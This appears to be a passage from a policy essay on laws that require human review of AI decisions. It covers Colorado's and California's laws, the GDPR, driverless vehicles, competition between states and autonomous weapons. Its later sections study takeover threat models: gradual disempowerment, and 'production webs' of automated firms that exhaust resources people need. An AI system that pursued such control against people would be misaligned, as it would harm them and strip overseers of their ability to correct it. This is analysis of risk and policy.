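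Colorado's law mostly resembles the sales tax. The law firm Davis Polk says it covers companies doing business in the state, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) says it regulates decisions about Colorado residents. A company doesn't need to have its head office in Colorado to be covered.

The supermarket chain with 40 jobs to fill in Denver would pay $4,200, or $105 per job filled, if 5% of the applicants it rejects ask for a review. A rival with its head office in Dallas would pay the same to fill the same jobs. If the Denver chain moved its head office to Dallas, it would save nothing on hiring for its Denver shops. Shoppers might pay slightly more for groceries, but neither chain would gain an advantage over the other.

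The rule can still drive away jobs that people can do from anywhere. The chain needs its cashiers in Denver, but it could put a call centre in Texas and hire Texans, or refuse to consider Coloradans for remote work. When Colorado began to require pay ranges in job advertisements in 2021, some national employers excluded Colorado residents from remote jobs rather than publish the pay. A rule tied to where people live still applies if a company moves its office, but it gives the company a reason to avoid people who live there.

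Whether a company leaves also depends on its size and how much of its business is in the state. A local chain has to comply or close, but a national company with 2% of its customers in Colorado may decide that the paperwork is not worth the trouble. It would be more likely to leave because of the fixed costs than because of the cost of each review.

### Claims processing sold abroad

Suppose a Denver company uses software to decide health insurance claims for an insurer in Toronto, and charges $2 a claim. If the company had to spend $6 on a human review of every claim, its price would rise to $8. If it had to review only denials, and it denied 10% of claims, reviews would add an average of 60 cents a claim, raising its price by 30% to $2.60. A competitor in Bangalore that charged $2 would probably win the contract.

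Colorado's law avoids this because it doesn't cover claims from the patients in Toronto, so the company can keep its price at $2. The Bangalore competitor also gains no advantage if it handles claims for a Colorado insurer, because the insurer owes its patients the same duties whoever does the work.

The GDPR covers both foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU and companies established in the EU, wherever their customers live. A Dublin insurer that sells policies in Canada would owe its Canadian customers the protection of Article 22, while a rival in Toronto would not. Article 22 binds whoever makes the decision, so it would not bind a Dublin company that only processes claims on a Canadian insurer's instructions. The EU AI Act likewise covers deployers in the EU and foreign deployers whose systems produce output for use there.

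Legislators who worry about exports can therefore limit a rule to local residents. Colorado's law then doesn't protect the Toronto patient, who has to rely on Canadian law. Legislators who want to protect local reviewing jobs would also need to specify where the reviewer must work, because otherwise an insurer can comply by hiring one in Manila.

A law can also cover foreign companies that regulators can't force to comply. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, tens of millions of euros, and the company has resisted paying. This is less of a problem in hiring and insurance, where companies usually have shops, staff or a licence in the jurisdiction.

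### Investment and profits after the GDPR

The GDPR is the best-studied digital rule with a wide territorial scope. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world by how much they sold to Europeans. After 2018, profits at the more exposed companies fell by about 8% and sales by about 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

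These results fit the sales tax comparison. A company's exposure depended on where its customers were, so a Californian firm that sold to Europeans could suffer more than a European firm that sold elsewhere. Lower profits in Europe do not show that European companies lost business to foreign ones in the same market.

Investors, however, did seem to favour American companies. In an early version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated that the number of weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and that the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The study covered only the first months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

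Other economists linked the GDPR to fewer apps and less data storage. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and find that half as many new apps entered the store. Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a cloud computing provider and found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to similar American firms. They estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%.

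These costs are serious, but human review can account for very little of them. Article 22 is one of the GDPR's 99 articles, and the 1995 directive already contained a similar right. A study that compares the years before and after 2018 therefore mostly measures the effect of what was new, such as stricter consent rules and much larger fines. App developers who left the store because of the GDPR probably weren't making consequential decisions about people.

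The gap between European and American technology companies also has older causes. Abiri draws on work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital rules are costly, especially for small firms. Bradford attributes the gap more to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labour markets.

### Late launches and slow adoption

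Several AI products reached the EU months after they launched in the United States. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Meta introduced its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later.

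None of these delays arose from a duty to have a person review decisions. The regulator's questions to Google concerned data protection, Meta's dispute was about using Europeans' posts to train its models, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules. These cases do show that large companies will keep a product out of a market of about 450 million people for months, but usually release it there eventually. Abiri notes a similar delay in China, where Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed its security.

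A human-in-the-loop law is less likely to delay a chatbot's release, because the duty usually falls on the organization using the AI. The developer can release its model on schedule, and a supermarket chain, for example, then has to decide whether to use it to reject job applicants. Any economic harm should therefore show up in how quickly employers, banks and insurers adopt AI.

European figures suggest that other factors affect AI adoption more than these rules do. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 42% of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% in Romania. Both countries are subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. A country can evidently adopt AI quickly under such a rule, though Denmark's rate might have been even higher without it.

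### Where the law requires a driver

Driverless vehicles offer a more direct test, because only some places require a person in the vehicle. A safety driver, who watches while the software drives, is a human on the loop.

By April 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in cities such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. None of these rides were in New York, where state law required a driver. When Waymo began testing in Manhattan and Brooklyn later that year, it had to put an employee behind the wheel.

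Trucks followed the same pattern. In 2025 Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, while California still did not allow heavy driverless trucks on its roads. But the law was not the only obstacle. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Texas did not require one.

In these cases, rules that required a person or barred vehicles without one clearly determined where companies offered the service, but had much less effect on where they were based. Waymo is based in California and Aurora in Pennsylvania. New York did not lose its taxi trade to Phoenix, because a taxi in Arizona can't serve trips in New York. New Yorkers went without a new service, and local taxi drivers kept their fares.

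The comparison overstates what most review laws would do. If a driver costs $25 an hour, a 20-minute ride includes more than $8 of labour, however well the software drives. Because the requirement applies to every minute of every journey, it removes most of the reason to automate. A six-minute check before a dismissal costs $6, and the company can still automate the rest of its personnel work. The rules most like a driver requirement are those that reserve a whole task for people, such as the state laws on therapy. A duty to review every decision in a cheap, high-volume service, such as the $2 claim, would have a similar effect.

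### Why governments retreated

Governments did not wait for better evidence, and their stated reasons were seldom specific to human review. The EU postponed its high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the consultancy Technopolis Group, some observers saw the proposal as yielding to pressure from the United States, and others warned that it would prolong uncertainty for companies already preparing. The second group has a good point about competitiveness, because a delay puts companies that paid to prepare on time at a disadvantage to those that waited.

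British ministers were more open about wanting growth when they relaxed Article 22. They said that their data legislation as a whole would add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but it also covered matters such as digital identity and a map of underground pipes, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of relaxing Article 22. The change also carried a commercial risk. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. If the Commission had refused to renew that finding, British exporters of data services could have lost more from the looser rule than they saved on human reviews. It renewed the finding in December 2025, after Parliament had passed the new law.

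Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, worried from the start that the state's 2024 law would deter "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements" in Colorado, as quoted by Cato. Dozens of small Colorado businesses told him the same. In August 2025 the state moved the law's start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the law.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 law removed much of what businesses had objected to, including a duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Polk explains. But it kept human review, which the 2024 law had provided for when someone appealed, and dropped an exemption for small businesses. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore reasonable. The complaints about lost business seem to have been mainly about duties other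 than human review.

The argument continued in the consultation on the detailed rules. Crenshaw asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules before applying them, or at least to phase in the duties, and complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the cost to businesses. Without one, neither Colorado nor the rules' opponents could say whether the rules would drive companies away. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules.

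California moved in the opposite direction after an initial veto. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, according to HR Dive. In his veto message, quoted by National Law Review, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), from the law firm Mintz, reports that he also believed the privacy agency's forthcoming rules already covered part of the field. He mainly objected to paperwork and overlap rather than to having a person decide who loses a job.

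The bill's author later introduced SB 947, which covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Employers must notify a worker only after the decision, and only if they relied primarily on the software. A breach carries a civil penalty of $500, far below Colorado's maximum of $20,000, but workers can also sue, according to California Employment Law Report (2026). SB 947 passed the Assembly by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10.

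Newsom signed it in September 2026, probably partly for political reasons. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions had put forward nine AI bills and said that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Governors fear losing voters as well as employers, and in California the fear of losing voters appears to have been stronger by 2026.

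### The executive order and xAI's lawsuit

American states also face pressure from Washington. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, whose stated aim is "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and named Colorado's 2024 law as excessive. Under the order, states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous could also lose some federal broadband money, even if no company leaves.

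An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to overturn it. Its first opportunity came on 9 April 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado. According to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the department claimed the law threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias".

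The main dispute was about the law's duties on discrimination, not human review. xAI also argued that Colorado had interfered with trade between states. American courts are most suspicious of state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders, so that claim depends partly on which companies the law covers. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, which applied wherever the pigs were raised. A review duty that covers every company making decisions about Coloradans should be easier to defend than one that exempts local firms.

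The case has been on hold since 27 April under an order in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also anticipated a replacement law. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI must ask for an injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado's final adoption of its rules. If that period began when the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November, it ends on 17 December 2026, but it may end later because the rules were still not final on 3 December.

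Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state cannot investigate or punish violations that occur before the court rules on the injunction or within 14 days after. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, an employer that ignored the law from 1 January to 15 March would escape any penalty for that period.

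Colorado's replacement law removed the discrimination duties at the centre of the suit, so many of xAI's claims challenge provisions that no longer exist. The federal campaign has continued anyway. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that a federal proposal in July still named the law Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

### The case that these rules do little harm

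Abiri argues that governments greatly overestimate how much regulation slows companies down, and cites examples from several industries. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms try new products under supervision. These firms received authorisation 40% faster than under the usual procedure, and they raised about 15% more money. In the United States, the median government review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. An analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

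The examples show that the design of a rule matters, but they do not show that rules cost nothing. The British figure compares one form of regulation with a slower form, not with an absence of regulation. The American drug regulator became faster partly because companies began to pay fees that let it hire more reviewers. A company can likewise avoid a queue for human review by employing enough reviewers, but it has to pay them. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. One estimate puts the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, at more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering certain loans.

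Abiri is mainly concerned with the race to build the most advanced AI. The argument that regulation is a drag on that race is especially weak for human-in-the-loop laws, because requiring a supermarket in Denver to have people review job applications doesn't slow a laboratory that is training its next model. The argument is stronger when applied to the adoption of AI, because the review does raise the supermarket's costs.

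Supporters of regulation also expect it to increase trust. Technopolis, a consultancy that works closely with the Commission's AI Office, argues that companies which prepare early avoid having to withdraw a system after a scandal or lawsuit and rebuild it. It also argues that one set of rules for 27 countries is cheaper to follow than the patchwork of American state laws. It offers no figures for either benefit. The first is plausible for human review, given what automated account closures have cost Uber, but customers will trust a review only if it catches mistakes. The second is an argument for any uniform rules, including lax ones.

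A place may lose less business if others copy its rule. South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's, and China and Brazil have their own versions of Article 22. If Canada adopted the same duty for private companies, a Dublin insurer would no longer be at a disadvantage there. Businesses can also spread a rule without new legislation when they use one procedure everywhere because it is simpler. People call this the "Brussels effect", and Cato describes a similar "Sacramento effect", in which suppliers design their products for California and smaller states get the same products. Cato regards this as a burden on those states, but a Californian employer might welcome competitors having the same costs.

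Large markets are best able to spread their rules in this way. Colorado has less than 2% of the American population, so a national employer might treat it as an exception or avoid hiring there for remote jobs. But its law takes effect on the same day as California's privacy rules. An employer that needs trained reviewers with the authority to change a decision in California can use many of the same people and procedures in Colorado.

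## Competition between states as machines outpace reviewers

Nobody has shown that requiring human review makes a jurisdiction lose much business today. Several researchers expect that to change as AI takes over more work. They argue that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need them, and that a state that keeps people involved will fall behind one that doesn't. If they are right, human-in-the-loop laws will become harder to keep just as people come to need them more.

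### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. People now steer economies and governments partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper puts more weight on these institutions' dependence on human work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers, and one that relies on soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse.

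Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, because they can pay off the elite and the army and have less need to listen to anyone else. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, and software replaced police officers and clerks, other governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised politicians on them and carried them out.

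This result can come about without anyone intending it. An employer who hires a human reviewer must pay payroll taxes and obey labour law, but neither applies to software that does the same job. Governments have a further motive to prefer software, because when it works as intended it doesn't take bribes, build a rival power base or object to an order on principle.

Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible safeguard, but point out its weaknesses. Oversight sacrifices some of the value that AI could produce, and the more it sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. It also works poorly if only some countries adopt it. The strongest economies might then be the ones whose people have the least influence. They conclude that such limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though the limits may be important steps towards sturdier measures.

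Cigna's batch signing, which kept the doctors' signatures but removed most of their work, makes the point about evasion easy to believe. If that point is right, a law can fail without anyone repealing it. The point about strong economies is harder to judge because it depends on how large the economic gap becomes. A stopgap can be worth having if it lasts long enough for people to build something better while they still have influence.

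### Production webs

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes how competition between companies could lead to the same outcome. In the paper's story, managers adopt software that recommends business decisions and soon let it manage their staff directly. Automated companies close deals faster, so they prefer to deal with each other. Companies that insist on human workers fail because they can't match the automated companies' prices. Eventually, automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web".

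In the story, life improves for most people at first, because goods are cheap and those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. But once the companies no longer need human workers or customers, they have no commercial reason to protect people. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

In an earlier scenario, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or fall behind.

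*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the story with a human-in-the-loop law at its centre. A steelmaker's purchasing software asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Automated suppliers quote a price in seconds, while the others need hours or days, so within months the steelmaker buys only from automated ones. Several governments then require human oversight of major business decisions. The companies prepare to move abroad or to reorganise as online entities with no legal home, and other countries offer them tax breaks. International agreements also fail, because any country that cheats captures the market.

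These scenarios are hypothetical, and the claim that companies would leave is weaker than it looks. Rules that protect a place's residents, like Colorado's, would still bind a company that moved abroad. Mines and power stations can't move, though their owners can stop investing in them.

The story is more convincing about purchasing. An order for iron ore is not a decision about a person, so none of the main laws on consequential decisions would require anyone to review it. A government that wanted people to control such orders would have to regulate the companies on its territory, which could then lose sales to foreign rivals. It could also refuse imports from companies that don't use reviewers, but its customs officers can't tell by inspecting a steel beam whether anyone checked the contract.

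### Why the disadvantage could grow

Suppose two steelmakers in different countries compete for an order. Preparing a bid takes each company 100 hours, and one country requires a person to spend five of those hours checking the bid. Then both companies buy software that does everything except the check much faster.

If a share h of a process must stay at human speed and the rest runs s times faster, the total speed-up is

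1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With h at 5% and s at 100, the regulated steelmaker works about 17 times faster than before. The five hours of checking remain however good the software gets, so it can never work more than 20 times faster, a limit its rival does not face.

| Speed of the software | Time per bid with the check | Time per bid without it | The rival is faster by a factor of |
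|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times human speed | 52.5 hours | 50 hours | 1.05 |
| 10 times | 14.5 hours | 10 hours | 1.45 |
| 100 times | 5.95 hours | 1 hour | 5.95 |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 hours | 6 minutes | 51 |

The legal duty is the same in every row. A legislature could pass it when it slowed companies by only 5% and find some years later that foreign competitors were 50 times faster. To keep the rival's lead to 10% when the software is 100 times faster than a person, the government would have to cut the check from five hours to about six minutes, which is enough time to sign off on a bid but hardly enough to read it.

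The formula measures how long one bid takes, not how many bids a company can make. Ten reviewers can check ten bids at once, so a company can keep growing if it pays for more reviewers. Review slows a process only if other steps have to wait for it. A manager who spends a day on the packer's dismissal doesn't delay any parcels, and a supervisor on the loop adds no delay unless she steps in.

The length of the other steps matters even more. If making and shipping the steel takes 500 hours in both countries, the customer waits about 506 hours from one steelmaker and 501 from the other. Few customers would care about a difference of 1%. But if robots and faster transport cut those 500 hours to five, the waits would be about 11 hours and six, and the check would account for nearly half of the longer wait.

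Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. In a well-known 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, the economy needs many different tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. Output then depends mostly on the tasks that are hardest to speed up, even if machines do all the others at almost no cost. In such a model, a review requirement reduces output only a little while building, shipping and laboratory work are slower than the reviewers, but reduces it much more once machines have sped up everything else.

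Catalini and colleagues go further and treat human checking as the main limit on growth, whether or not a law requires it. On their account, a country can't escape this limit by repealing its review law, because somebody still has to check whether the machines' work is good. Which steelmaker comes out ahead depends on whether they are right. If the five-hour check finds mistakes that would have lost the company money, the rival will eventually lose money by skipping it, but if the check finds nothing, the rival wins.

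How far machines already outpace people depends on the task. Trading programs buy and sell shares far faster than anyone can watch. Critch and Russell recount that in the "flash crash" of 2010, such programs wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes, and people could only repair the damage afterwards. Software development is moving the same way. Anthropic has replaced most of its coding agent's requests for approval with an automated check. By contrast, a driverless lorry drives from Dallas to Houston at about the same speed as any other lorry.

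It is hard to predict how quickly the gap will widen elsewhere, and past forecasts have tended to be too cautious. Grey and Segerie report that professional forecasters in 2021 expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

### Two games between states

A state deciding whether to drop its review rule has to count the mistakes that reviewers would have caught, even if the speed advantage is large. Suppose a state that drops the rule gains 5 units from faster decisions, 4 of them from business taken from the other state. The table shows the first state's result in two cases that differ only in the loss from the extra mistakes, all of which happen in the first state.

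| The first state | The other state keeps its rule | The other state drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its rule | 0 | −4 |
| Drops it, and the mistakes cost 2 | +3 | −1 |
| Drops it, and the mistakes cost 7 | −2 | −6 |

When the harm from mistakes is 2, the first state does better by dropping its rule whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if the other keeps its rule, and loses 1 instead of 4 if the other drops it. The other state faces the same choice, so both drop their rules and end up at −1, although each would have had 0 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game Grey and Segerie have in mind when their international agreements collapse. To avoid this outcome, the two states need a treaty they can enforce.

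When the mistakes cost 7, the first state does better by keeping the rule, whatever the other state does. No treaty is needed, because a state that drops its rule mainly hurts itself. It still takes 4 units of business from its neighbour, so the neighbour has reason to complain but no reason to drop its own rule.

With these numbers, the dilemma arises only if the mistakes cost between 1 and 5 units. If they cost less than 1, both states gain when both drop the rule, so on economic grounds neither should have had it. Real governments don't know these numbers, but they can consider what would raise or lower them.

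How much a state loses by dropping the rule depends partly on how well its reviewers catch errors. If they miss most errors, as reviewers did in many of the experiments, the state loses little by dismissing them. Better review increases that loss and can move the state out of the dilemma altogether. A government worried about foreign competition therefore has a reason to make its reviews effective as well as cheap.

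States are also more likely to drop a human-review rule when the resulting errors harm people in other countries. When software wrongly dismisses a worker, the worker and the worker's family and landlord usually live in the country that allowed it. But a bank that lends recklessly abroad, or a factory that pollutes a shared river, does part of its damage to foreigners.

How much of the gain from faster decisions comes at the expense of rivals in other jurisdictions depends on the type of business. A steelmaker that answers every request first can take orders from the whole world, while a supermarket in Denver that hires faster takes no business from Canada. This is a reason to expect human review of dismissals, loans and medical cover to last longer than review of purchasing.

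A state that drops its human-review rule could also harm itself and still see growth figures that seem to justify the decision. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which output meets measured targets without giving people what they wanted, so recorded production is high but the real benefit is small. A company that ships such output books the revenue now, while the harm builds up unseen. This account is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the hidden harm in a national economy.

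Finally, the table is based on the assumption that governments care about the same things as their citizens. The gradual disempowerment argument is largely about how they might stop doing so. If officials gain obedient software and citizens lose influence, the government may see a benefit in a change that most of the population would consider a loss. A country could then drop human review even though its people would be better off keeping it.

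States can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma because they deal with each other year after year and can respond to cheating in kind, but they have to detect the cheating first. Anyone can read a foreign statute, but finding out whether reviewers open the files is much harder. Reporters needed internal records to expose Cigna's batch signing, and a foreign inspector would need the same kind of access to thousands of companies.

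### Weapons and nuclear launch decisions

Agreeing to keep people in control is especially hard for states when the decisions are military, because the slower side in a battle may lose a ship or a city, while a slower company might lose an order for steel. The EU AI Act, the main civilian law, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The Pentagon has had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use, but the Pentagon can waive that review when the military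 need is urgent.

The directive is therefore closer to Article 14 of the EU AI Act than to a rule that puts a human in the loop. It is also a policy that the Pentagon can change unilaterally. Its terms are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes it harder to negotiate a treaty limiting them.

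American policy moved quickly towards more autonomy in 2026. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress showed some interest in limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports a committee vote, but the rules are still some way from becoming law.

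The wider negotiations made little progress when the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

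The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. JURIST reports that the Swiss hosts called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Armies will therefore have at least two more years to build and use the weapons before any treaty could restrict them.

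States have reached more agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, without waiting for China or Russia.

The difference between drones and nuclear weapons fits the two games. A drone that waits ten seconds for a person's approval may miss its target, and an enemy can jam the radio link that carries the approval. An army that removes the person gains an advantage, and many of the people harmed by its mistakes are on the other side. With nuclear weapons, a state gains little from saving a few minutes, and launching on a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. Even a state that trusts none of its rivals therefore has good reason to keep a person in the process. In 1983, the Soviet officer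 Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

The nuclear statement is weak evidence that states can solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the states that made it may not have been in one. It also provides for no inspections and gives no details about the software leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a program's assessment to go on could approve a nuclear launch without meaningfully reviewing it.

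Civilian review rules fall somewhere between these two cases. Few countries would gain much from dismissing warehouse workers faster than their neighbours do. Grey and Segerie point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as an example of successful cooperation. Scientists agreed on the danger, manufacturers had substitutes, and the treaty gave poorer countries money and technology. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which reduced the benefit of staying out.

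An agreement on human review would lack several of these advantages. Researchers don't agree on how much harm results when human review is missing, and it is harder to check whether a person thought about a decision than to test a refrigerator for a banned gas. Countries that want an agreement could still start with a narrow one among themselves. More than 100 states banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear Russia, so even a popular agreement can lose members when a rival outside it becomes more threatening.

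### Objections to the argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as what drives events and people as passive. In their account, each loss of human influence leads to another. Jedlička finds almost nothing in it that counteracts these losses, such as strikes, protest movements or governments that change course after a scandal.

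Workers have often resisted automation. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. California's unions, which won most of the AI laws they sought in 2026, illustrate the political pressure that the gradual disempowerment argument tends to leave out.

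The older examples are less encouraging. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI removes this leverage, and that police might use software to control the protests. On that view, resistance is most likely to succeed early, which is a reason to pass durable protections while workers can still stop production.

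Another objection to the production web story is that an automated company still has owners. If its software does what they want, the profits should go to people, and the company would have no reason to use up the oxygen its shareholders breathe. This is a good reply to the most extreme version of the story, which depends on the software pursuing something other than its owners' interests. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares, and even owners may not keep their influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

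Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The EU has strong labour protections and social insurance, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States leaves more to the market. These systems are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and for different purposes. Some might keep people involved in decisions long after others have stopped, and voters elsewhere could compare the results.

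Kulveit and colleagues fear that states which sideline people will become richer and stronger than those which don't. Differences between countries are therefore part of their concern, though they are also a fair objection to any forecast in which every country follows the same path. A country can keep its human review rules for as long as its voters want them if review makes its companies 1% slower, but probably not if its main industries are 50 times slower than their foreign rivals.

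## Protections that do not need a reviewer on every case

Requiring a person to review every decision costs more as the number of cases grows, and it delays fast software more than slow software. Some lawyers and economists would therefore use human judgment less often. People could approve a whole system in advance, check a sample of its decisions, hear appeals or award damages for its mistakes.

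Suppose a state office uses software to decide 100,000 unemployment benefit claims a year. The office could use any of these methods, and each would find different mistakes.

### Approving the system before use

Green found little evidence that officials can oversee algorithms as policies expect, and proposes "institutional oversight" of government systems. An agency would have to justify the system in writing, and the public or an elected body would then have to approve it.

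The justification starts by ruling out uses that governments should ban however accurate the software is. Green includes face recognition by police among these. For anything else, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the software has passed rigorous, open tests, the software can decide mostly or entirely alone. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add software only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. The agency would test it with laypeople first, which is quick, and then with the staff who would use it.

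In the benefits office, software could check whether a claimant earned enough last year to qualify, since that is mostly arithmetic. A caseworker should probably decide whether the claimant had a good reason to quit a job, which requires judgment.

Green's local model for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take public comments and explain how they responded, as federal agencies already do with new regulations.

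This process makes the agency's leaders answer for choosing the system, so they can't easily blame a caseworker who had 72 seconds per claim. It doesn't give any claimant a hearing, and it won't catch a mistake that nobody thought to test for. The cost is mostly fixed, because the report and experiments cost about the same for 500 claims as for 100,000.

The weak point is that the agency produces the evidence. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. When Yorke dropped those questions, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. An agency could show its council a figure like the 79% without mentioning that it had dropped cases. Councillors would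 need an independent expert to read the tests, or their approval could become no more of a check than a hurried reviewer's signature.

### A right to an automated decision

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. Where AI outperforms humans, people would have a right to demand it and organisations would have a duty to use it. Lobel criticises legislators for judging machines by their failures without asking how often people fail. A fair comparison, in Lobel's view, would cover performance, access, opacity, how easily someone can trace a failure, the prospects for improvement, and liability.

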